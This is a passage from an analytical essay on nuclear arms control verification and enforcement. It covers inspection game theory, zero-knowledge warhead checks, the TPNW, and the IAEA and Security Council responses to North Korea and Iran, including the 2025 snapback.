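The commitment has to be believable, because once a state is complying, inspectors have a reason to skip the visit, and if they do, the state has a reason to cheat again. As a result, some cheating persists in the simplest inspection game without commitment. Suppose a visit prevents the loss from any cheating, and the inspectors consider that loss 20 times as bad as the burden of a visit. They are willing to visit only if they think the chance of cheating is at least 5 per cent, so in equilibrium the state cheats 5 per cent of the time. A heavier penalty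 does not change this rate, because the inspectors respond by visiting less often.

*Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* reports that perverse effects can persist even when the inspector commits first. The objection applies less to the IAEA than to a police force that sets its own patrols, because member states agree in advance on the agency's budget and how often it visits. A binding schedule of inspection rates is therefore worth having even when every party appears to be complying.

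### Violations that leave traces

Dresher's model suits violations that inspectors can catch only while they are happening. But diverted plutonium will still be missing at the next stocktaking, so the timing of inspections affects how soon inspectors notice a diversion more than whether they notice it.

Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a year with a thorough inventory at the end and one extra visit after the first, second or third quarter. The inspectors do best by choosing these dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively. A state that times its violation well can then expect to escape detection for five and a half months. A fixed visit in the middle of the year would allow it six months at most, so random timing shortens the delay by only about two weeks. Three fixed visits, one after each of the first three quarters, would cut the delay to three months.

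In this model, the state gains the same amount for every quarter it goes undetected. To deter a violation, the penalty must exceed four quarters' gains if there is no extra visit, but only 1.83 quarters' gains if there is one randomly timed visit, provided that the visit always reveals the violation. But the gain from a nuclear weapons programme does not grow evenly over time. A few more weeks undetected may be worth little until the state has enough material for a bomb, and a great deal after that.

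### Where the calculation fails

The most uncertain figures are *G* and *L*. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that analysts can often estimate them only very roughly, or not at all. Outsiders may even mistake a ruler's gain for a loss. Roberts observes that confrontation with the United States gave Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il legitimacy at home, so a penalty that impoverished the country may have hurt its ruler much less. Such a ruler might also value a bomb as protection against invasion or overthrow, so *G* could be far larger than any penalty other governments were willing to impose. If *G* were 99 times *L*, inspectors would have to catch more than 99 per cent of attempts.

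Leaders also act on their own estimate of the chance of being caught. If the loss is nine times the gain and inspectors would catch 30 per cent of violations, the expected loss from cheating exceeds the expected gain. A leader who thinks the chance is 5 per cent will cheat anyway, and better inspections will not stop him unless he hears about them and believes they work. Iraq began its crash programme in 1990 while inspectors were still visiting the fuel it planned to use. It is hard to tell from such a case whether the leader misjudged the risk or accepted it. NIPP (2021), an American defence policy institute, suggests comparing past violations by asking why deterrence failed and whether the violator had more at stake than the states that were supposed to enforce the agreement.

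A penalty also loses its effect if the state expects nobody to impose it. If the state thinks other governments will impose the penalty with probability *c*, its expected loss when caught is *cL*, and the condition becomes *p* > *G*/(*G* + *cL*). If the penalty is nine times the gain and governments would impose it one time in ten, the required detection probability rises from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. Iklé's double sacrifice makes a low *c* likely, because punishing a violator also burdens the governments that do it. Roberts called the record on Iraq and North Korea largely "sordid", and blamed the enforcers' lack of capability or will.

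Detection that comes too late hardly deters. A state that already has a bomb keeps most of its gain and can threaten anyone who tries to punish it, so *p* should be the chance that inspectors find a violation while others can still stop it. This is also why some strategists would threaten to sabotage a rival's advanced AI project before it succeeds, instead of promising to punish it afterwards.

Suppose inspectors eventually find 90 per cent of secret programmes, but only a third of those in time. The probability of timely detection is then 30 per cent. If a violator loses nothing when discovered late, a penalty of nine times the gain will deter it only if it believes there is more than a one-in-four chance that governments will impose the penalty.

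## Inspecting existing weapons without revealing secrets

More inspection makes cheating more likely to be caught, but it can also endanger a state that complies. Inspectors who search a missile base for banned warheads may learn how to attack the base. Iran has made a similar allegation about inspections at its nuclear sites. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. It matters most for existing weapons, because they are among a state's best-guarded secrets.

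### The trade-off between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm itself and another wants to prevent it. Without a deal, the first state arms and the second may respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which are costly. A deal avoids these costs. The second state can use the savings to reward the first for complying, and can withdraw the reward if it catches the first state cheating. The first state will comply if

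$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda M$$

The left side is what a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. *S* is the saving from the deal, *k* is the cost of one period of secret work, and λ is the chance that the work succeeds in that period. *M* is how much better off the state would be newly armed than caught and punished. τ is the chance that the other side notices an unsuccessful attempt, and δ is a discount for having to wait until the next period.

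Suppose everything in dispute is worth 20. War would leave the inspecting state with 13 and the other with 5, so a deal saves 2. If the other state armed itself first, it could get 15, so *M* is 10. Let *k* be 0.1 and δ be 0.95. The inspecting state must then notice at least 39 per cent of unsuccessful attempts if secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, and at least 93 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent.

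Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it, the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, which must also meet a security requirement. Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

In the example with the 10 per cent chance of success, the deal collapses once inspections make war worth more than about 14.1 to the inspecting state. Suppose satellites alone would catch 20 per cent of attempts. If war becomes worth another 0.3 for every ten percentage points that inspectors add to the detection rate, they can safely raise it to about 57 per cent, which is more than enough. If the increase is 1 instead of 0.3, they have to stop at 31 per cent, and no deal is possible.

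The trade-off is mildest when few other secrets are near the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The first involves a few large plants, while the second could require inspectors to search many military bases for work that is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise.

### How well the model fits history

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing in Britain's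 promise to defend it against Germany.

In Iraq, the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal serious weapons work. Inspectors who investigated either would learn how he guarded himself. At the time, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying about this. American leaders mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons.

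Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that, without the trade-off, Iraq could have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. The inspectors who returned in November 2002 could enter presidential sites, and the United States invaded anyway. More time for inspections might have reassured Washington, but its official policy since 1998 had been to support Saddam's removal, whatever inspectors found.

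The model is also hard to test because it depends mainly on how severe officials believed the trade-off to be. Soviet leaders refused inspections of their intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s but accepted them in the 1987 treaty that eliminated those missiles. They did so partly because the inspection plan was narrower and partly because the leadership had decided its generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. This suggests that domestic politics matters more than Coe and Vaynman allow. In a later book, Vaynman gives it a larger role, arguing that leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach agreements.

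Governments can also use inspection proposals as a tactic. The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* cites evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. The failure of talks over inspections therefore does not show that either side wanted a deal. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending a milder trade-off would have prevented.

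### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. They asked for seven visits a year in the Soviet Union, which offered two or three.

Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the number of visits the West demanded came from a calculation about earthquakes. The United States had wanted one visit for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such events a year and American scientists up to 100, which gave 12 to 20 visits. Better instruments then let Washington reduce its demand. By February 1963, according to the State Department's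 *Memorandum for the File* (1963), American officials expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year and thought that other information might explain as many as half of them.

Suppose 20 events remained and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, they would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 35 per cent chance with seven. The deterrence condition would then require a penalty of at least 5.7 times the gain with three visits and at least 1.9 times with seven. If four of the 20 events were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 51 per cent with three visits and 85 per cent with seven.

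Dean thought a small quota would be even weaker in practice, because the United States would always keep one visit in reserve and argue over whether to use the others. In April, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested one way to avoid this in a joint letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The parties could agree on a quota for several years, and inspectors could draw on it as needed.

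The Soviet offer of two or three inspections was unrelated to earthquakes. Premier Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy in January that he considered inspections unnecessary and had made the offer solely to reach an agreement. He also believed that Dean had already offered two to four, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, in a conversation without an official interpreter. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. According to a 1963 American paper quoted by Coe and Vaynman, Moscow's main fear was that access to its territory "might yield additional target information".

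In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept reasonable precautions against espionage while inspectors travelled to a site. He also thought the two sides could make special arrangements if a tremor occurred near a sensitive base. But the Soviet Union wanted to settle the number of visits before the rules for conducting them, while the Western governments wanted the rules first. At the Geneva disarmament conference (ENDC), the American delegation said its figure of seven visits depended on particular inspection arrangements.

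In July, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. On 5 August, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground tests continued. Other countries could detect the banned tests without entering Soviet territory.

This outcome fits the model, since the three governments made a deal only where they could do without inspectors. Secrecy explains less well why they couldn't settle the difference between three inspections and seven. American satellites were already photographing the Soviet Union, and four extra visits to small areas would probably have revealed little more. Khrushchev regarded any inspection as a concession, and Kennedy had to satisfy Congress, so neither could easily compromise even if the military risk was small.

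### Managed access and information barriers

Under managed access, the host lets inspectors check what they came for but limits what else they can see. The host may cover equipment, switch off computer screens or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching the whole building. The 1987 missile treaty used a similar approach at a Soviet factory that still made a permitted missile. American inspectors had a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type, without learning the design of the permitted ones.

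Covering works well for large objects with a known shape, but covering a warhead hides the evidence inspectors need. They can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is meant to prevent this by sealing the detector and its computer inside a case that shows only a green or red light.

The computer can check for attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system between 1996 and 2002 but never put it into use. A lump of plutonium that isn't part of a weapon could pass this test. The computer can also compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This test is harder to cheat, but the template is a secret that the host must protect.

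With either method, both sides have to trust the case. The host may fear a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake. If the host supplies several identical cases, the inspectors can pick one for the test and take another apart. But the host is unlikely to let them examine the one used in the test, because it may have recorded secret data.

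### A warhead test that records no secret

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test in which the detectors never record the secret in readable form. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography that lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their test, the statement is that two warheads are identical.

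To illustrate the principle, suppose a host has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove to an inspector that the numbers are equal without revealing them. The host secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two bags. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which bag to combine with which cup, then counts 100 marbles in each combination. The inspector learns that the cups held the same number of marbles, but not what that number was.

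If the second cup held only 30 marbles, the host could try to hide this by putting 70 in one of the bags. But half the time the coin toss would pair that bag with the wrong cup, and the totals would be 107 and 93. A cheat has a 50 per cent chance of passing one round, a 3 per cent chance of passing five and about one chance in a thousand of passing ten.

With warheads, the steps are:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, for example by picking a deployed missile at random, so that the host is unlikely to have prepared a fake.
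2. The host privately loads two sets of detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead should produce.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the one due for dismantlement.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead, and the detectors add the neutrons that get through to the counts already loaded.
5. The inspectors read the totals. If both objects match the negatives, the total is about the same everywhere.

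*ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, compares this to placing a photograph on top of its negative, which leaves a flat grey image. A fake would leave a visible pattern.

Neutron counts vary at random, which limits how small a difference inspectors can detect. If the agreed total is 5,000 counts at each point, the standard deviation is about 71, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Raising the total to 50,000 reduces this to about 0.4 per cent. The host must also give the loaded counts natural random variation. If the loaded counts were steady, inspectors could use the remaining variation to work out how many neutrons had passed through the warhead.

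The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a laboratory version that compared arrangements of metal cubes. Its detectors contained droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics for either side to tamper with.

Neutron images reveal shape and density better than they distinguish isotopes, so a fake made of the wrong uranium isotope might pass. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addressed this in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). They used high-energy photons because each isotope responds to them differently, and they masked the result with a foil whose composition the inspector did not know. The method distinguished stand-ins containing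 uranium from hoaxes containing lead.

Neither experiment used a real warhead. Genuine warheads of the same type may differ slightly because of age or manufacturing, and even a small misalignment could make identical objects look different. In either case, an honest host would fail the test, and the resulting pattern might reveal part of the design. The reference warhead must also be genuine, because if it is a fake, every matching fake will pass.

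After the test, inspectors have to follow the warhead until the host has dismantled it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way for states to commit to records of their warheads and prove that they are keeping to a limit without revealing sensitive operational data. Some researchers hope to use similar methods to check AI chips. But no test or register can reveal a warhead that its owner never declared.

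### What the TPNW requires of a state that disarms

Undeclared warheads matter most under a total ban. Article 4 of the TPNW offers a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can eliminate its weapons first and then cooperate with an international authority that verifies that it has done so. Or it can join first, take its weapons out of operation immediately, and destroy them under a legally binding plan, a route known at the UN as "join then eliminate".

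The state must submit that plan within 60 days of the treaty taking effect for it. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the parties gave disarming states ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years. A disarming state must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that can provide credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The treaty sets a lower standard for parties that never had nuclear weapons, which need only keep the safeguards they already have, even if these do not include the Additional Protocol.

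Under the treaty text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a "competent international authority" is to "negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of nuclear-weapons programmes". The treaty does not specify which body this is, how inspectors would authenticate a warhead, or what should happen if they found a violation. According to *TPNW Informal Working Group* by ICAN, the campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize for promoting the treaty, the 2022 meeting set up a group to work on choosing the authority.

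There is a reasonable case for waiting to create an inspectorate, because a nuclear-armed state that joined would want a say in who inspected its arsenal. But someone would then have to create it while the ten-year deadline was running. Its staff could not simply open warheads, because Article I of the NPT means inspectors from non-nuclear states must not learn how to build them.

The TPNW's first Review Conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, did little to fill this gap. Participants stressed the need to advance a verification mechanism, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) had reported that delegates would work on a five-year action plan. The Associated Press account of the outcome, in WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear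 nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, mentions no decision on the authority.

The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but they postponed a trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land. They also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The treaty had 75 parties, and 46 other countries attended as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

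### How inspectors checked South Africa's arsenal

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had completed six bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled. Technicians melted down the uranium parts, and the government joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk did not reveal the programme until March 1993, so IAEA inspectors never had to authenticate a warhead.

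Inspectors checked whether all the uranium was there by comparing the declared stock with what the enrichment plant could have produced, using its daily operating records and measurements of its depleted uranium. The first calculations showed an apparent shortage of uranium-235, which the inspectors resolved after further work with the plant's staff. They also interviewed people from the weapons programme, examined the former weapons buildings and watched workers make two unused test shafts unusable.

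The IAEA found no indication that South Africa's declared stock was incomplete or that any part of its weapons programme had survived. That conclusion is persuasive because the government wanted inspectors to succeed and gave them unusually wide access. The programme was also small and young enough that its records and staff were available. But the government had destroyed many of its weapons documents, and inspectors might have missed a bomb if it had wanted to keep one.

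### The margin of error in a large arsenal

The same method is much weaker for a large arsenal. In 1996, the US government reported that it had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since 1944. Its records and its actual stock differed by 2.8 tonnes, which is only about 2.5 per cent of the total but equals 350 significant quantities. Most of the difference was probably measurement error and material left in equipment or waste, as at Tokai. There is no evidence that anyone hid a stockpile, but a foreign inspector could not rule that out from the accounts alone.

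By comparison, six bombs with one significant quantity of uranium each would contain 150 kg of uranium-235, and 2.5 per cent of that is less than 4 kg.

Inspectors can check the records by examining old plants. In 1993, the physicist Steve Fetter proposed "nuclear archaeology", which uses the changes that neutrons left in a reactor's structure to estimate how much plutonium it made. Even if such measurements were accurate to 2 per cent, the uncertainty for 100 tonnes of plutonium would be 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities. Interviews, satellite pictures and intelligence could make a hidden stockpile less likely, but a state that joined a total ban would have to accept that a former rival might still have dozens of bombs.

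### Would the ability to rebuild deter cheating?

The American writer Jonathan Schell thought that a ban could survive this uncertainty. In *The Abolition* (1984), he argued that states would still know how to make nuclear weapons after dismantling them. If each kept the ability to rebuild within weeks, a state that cheated would gain only a brief advantage before its rivals had bombs again, so it would have little reason to cheat. Schell wanted the agreement to openly permit preparations for rebuilding, along with defences that could stop a small attack.

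This is a form of the military restoration that Iklé considered a weak penalty. Schell would answer that fast enough rearmament deters cheating without a penalty, because it removes any gain from it.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who won the Nobel prize for his work on conflict, disagreed. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he described "a nervous world" in which countries would have plans to rebuild their weapons at the first alarm and to attack one another's bomb factories before they could produce anything. In a crisis, each government would fear that its rival had already started rebuilding, and the first to finish could threaten or destroy the others' facilities.

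Suppose two rivals can each build their first bombs in 90 days. If one starts secretly, and the other takes 30 days to notice and 10 to decide, the violator has bombs 40 days before its rival. Schell's argument holds only if the violator cannot use those 40 days to destroy its rival's factories. Spreading the factories out and burying them would help, but it would also give every state more places to hide a violation. If a state has kept bombs from its old arsenal, its lead is 90 days plus the time its rival needs to notice and decide.

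Schelling has the better argument about crises. Rearmament does not stop a violation, so it cannot satisfy the time condition, and the preparations that let states rearm quickly also shorten every state's breakout time. Schell's argument is stronger in calmer times, when a government would have to risk starting a new arms race to gain a lead of a few weeks.

Allowing small arsenals would reduce the danger that Schelling described. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less. Twenty hidden bombs could be decisive against a country that had none, but would matter much less against a country with 100 bombs that could survive an attack. However, the permitted weapons would remain, along with the risk that someone will use them.

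## From a finding to a penalty: who judges and who acts

An inspector who finds evidence of a violation has no power to stop it. The IAEA's Board of Governors and the Security Council decide how to respond, and the governments on both bodies can wait as long as they like. The Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme five days after the country tested a bomb. IAEA samples had contradicted the country's declaration fourteen years earlier.

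### How a referral works

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the 35 governments on the Board. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the IAEA's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*, an article by Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the agency, notes that the last three steps can happen one after another or all at once.

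VCDNP (2022), a study from a Vienna research centre, points out that the Board has a duty to report non-compliance. But the Statute sets no deadline. ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) observes that the Board has considerable discretion over which breaches count as non-compliance, and apparently over how long it can delay the report.

No state has a veto on the Board, which can find non-compliance by a simple majority. The Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of its five permanent members can block a decision. The Board has reported Iran twice and North Korea several times, and the dates show where the time went:

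| | North Korea | Iran, first referral | Iran, second referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Summer 1992 | August 2002 | 2019 |
| Board finds non-compliance | 1 April 1993 | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Board votes to report it | 1 April 1993 | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| First Council sanctions in response | 14 October 2006 | 23 December 2006 | None reported by mid-November 2026 |

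### North Korea, 1992–2006

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors could check the date because fresh plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year and about 14 per cent in three years. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, though nobody could tell how much more.

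In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding reprocessing waste. North Korea called them military sites and refused. On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, and on 1 April the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance. The finding came quickly, less than a year after the first inspection.

The Council then asked North Korea to reconsider but threatened no penalty, and China still abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994 it began unloading the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past production. The United States started seeking sanctions and considered bombing the site, but former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped restart talks.

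Under the resulting Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring in return for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal postponed the disputed inspection until construction of the new reactors was well under way. Construction never got that far, and inspectors still do not know how much plutonium North Korea had made by 1992.

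The deal came more than two years after the samples. By then, American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. But the deal kept some 8,000 fuel rods, containing roughly 25 kg of plutonium, in storage for eight years. That was a better result than anything the Council achieved in this period, though North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment.

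The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 over enrichment. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Board reported this to the Council on 12 February. The Council met in April and took no action.

North Korea said it had reprocessed all the stored fuel by the end of June 2003. If so, its breakout time for the plutonium was about six months. The Council took 45 months from the withdrawal announcement to impose sanctions. China opposed sanctions during those years, but nobody put them to a vote, so it never had to cast a veto. After North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, the Council agreed on sanctions in five days, which suggests that the earlier delay had little to do with procedure.

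### Iran, 2002–2013

Most of the delay in Iran's case came before the Council was involved. By November 2003, fifteen months after the exiled opposition group revealed the Natanz site, inspectors had established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years. The Board censured Iran that month, but PBS (2003) reported that European governments would not support the finding of non-compliance that the United States wanted.

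Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment during the talks. They feared that a referral would end the suspension. Delaying it was reasonable, because idle centrifuges bring a state no closer to a bomb. But Iran also benefited from the delay. Hassan Rouhani, then its chief negotiator, reportedly said later that Iran had used the talks to complete its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan.

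Iran restarted conversion in August 2005. The following month the American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, told the Board that two years of effort had met with continued obstruction and that the Statute required a report (Scoop, *U.S. Believes Its Time To Report Iran to SC*). The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September but did not vote to report it until February 2006. In July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and on 23 December it imposed its first sanctions.

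More than 52 months had passed since Natanz became public, 37 of them before the Board's finding. In 2002 Iran had no working enrichment plant, so its breakout time was probably several years and governments could accept some delay. But the first sanctions did not stop the programme. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges running at the end of 2006 and about 19,000 installed by 2013, when it accepted an interim deal.

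By then the Council had passed three more rounds of sanctions. The United States and the European Union added much harsher ones, which roughly halved Iran's oil exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) credits UN and other sanctions with slowing the programme, although Iran's ability to produce bomb material kept improving. If a response ends when the violator stops expanding its programme, the response to Natanz took more than eleven years. Meanwhile, Iran's breakout time had fallen to two or three months. The time condition had failed, and Iran had no bomb in 2013 because it had not tried to break out.

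### Reversing the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted a faster penalty. Baruch had proposed in 1946 to abolish the veto on punishments, which the Soviet Union would not accept. Snapback, the procedure in Resolution 2231, keeps the veto but changes what the Council votes on:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may then propose a resolution to keep the sanctions suspended. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
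3. The Council has 30 days from the complaint to adopt it.
4. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically when the 30 days end.

A permanent member can protect an ally from ordinary sanctions by voting no. Under snapback, the vote is on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a no from any permanent member brings the sanctions back. Seven members could also bring them back by abstaining, since that would leave at most eight of the nine votes needed to continue the relief.

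The process is fast partly because the complaining state needs no finding from the IAEA and does not have to convince anyone else. The United States tried to use the process in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that its withdrawal could not change that.

The deal's remaining members and the Council's president replied that the United States had lost the right to complain. The UN secretary-general declined to act while the matter was uncertain, and the attempt failed. So even an automatic penalty works only if other governments accept that someone has validly triggered it.

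### Snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, only 51 days before the procedure was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the sanctions relief. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reported that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. The draft fell five votes short of passing, so nobody needed to veto it.

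A week later, Russia and China tried to extend the deadline to April 2026 and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, which was the evening of 27 September in New York.

Russia had set out its objections beforehand in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025). It argued that a complaint to the Council had to go through the deal's own dispute procedure first, and that the Europeans had not properly completed it. The secretary-general's report, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (United Nations, 2025), records that Russia, China and Iran said the Europeans had broken their own commitments and therefore could not punish Iran for doing the same. It also records the Europeans' reply that they had activated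 the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this at the time.

The wording of the resolution favored the Europeans. It lets a participant complain if it believes there is a serious breach, and unlike the United States in 2020, they were still participants in the deal. As a matter of fairness, the objection about their own conduct is harder to dismiss, because in 2023 they kept missile-related sanctions that the deal had scheduled for removal.

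Thirty days is fast for the Council, but American intelligence had estimated Iran's breakout time at less than a week that May. Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, and the Europeans waited more than six years to make the complaint that started the thirty days. According to the secretary-general's report, Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew to nearly 50 times the limit.

They had a reason to wait, because snapback can work only once and using it ends the threat. A state that has lost its sanctions relief also has less reason to keep its side of the bargain. During the 30 days, Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but it later declared that agreement void. Iranian officials have suggested that Iran might leave the NPT in response to snapback, although they say it would still not build a bomb.

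### Sanctions without a committee

On paper, the restored resolutions ban Iran from enriching uranium, restrict its arms and missile trade, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. Russia and China do not recognise the restored resolutions and maintain that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions ended on 18 October 2025.

Russia and China have also used the Council's other procedures to keep the sanctions from working. A committee of Council members normally oversees a UN sanctions regime, and a panel of experts investigates who is evading it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the Iran committee had no chair more than nine months into 2026 and could not work. Russia and China also rejected eight experts whom the UN secretariat had proposed for the panel in April. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to extend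 the panel's mandate for a year, which had eleven votes in favour.

The British ambassador said the sanctions remained binding on every UN member, which is also the Western governments' legal view. But snapback removed the veto only from the decision to restore the sanctions. Russia and China could still use it to block the bodies meant to monitor compliance, as Russia had done with the North Korea panel in 2024. A better design would have applied the same automatic rule to the committee and the panel.

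It is hard to say how much the returned sanctions have cost Iran, because the United States had already been sanctioning its oil and banks since 2018.

### The second referral

Snapback punished Iran for exceeding the limits of the 2015 deal. The IAEA's Board dealt with a separate matter, Iran's duties under the NPT. For years, inspectors had been asking about uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over its "many failures" to cooperate since 2019, in the words of the draft quoted by PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

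The Board waited almost fifteen months before reporting that finding to the Council. It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. By then the Board was also concerned about Iran's refusal to account for its enriched uranium or to let inspectors into the bombed plants.

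Iran's ambassador told the Board that day that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The American ambassador said a day later that the resolution was needed to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action.

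The Council took up the case on 27 October. It adopted its agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Russia and China voting against holding the discussion and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). Russia and China could not veto the agenda because agenda votes are procedural. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for access. Iran's representative accused the Council of silence about the attacks on his country, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. Neither outlet reports any decision on penalties.

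In November, Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat had ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The referral put Iran's breach on the record and might make it easier for individual governments to justify their own sanctions, but it has not yet got inspectors into an enrichment plant.

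### Iraq in 2003 and the opposite error

In Iraq, the United States and Britain acted early on the evidence they had and were wrong, so the delays over North Korea and Iran don't by themselves show that governments should act sooner on whatever evidence they have.

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not. The resolution did not settle who would decide whether Iraq had failed. France, Russia and China said that it did not automatically authorize force and that the Council would have to judge any breach. The United States and Britain argued that a breach would revive the authority to use force the Council had granted in 1990, before the first Gulf War.

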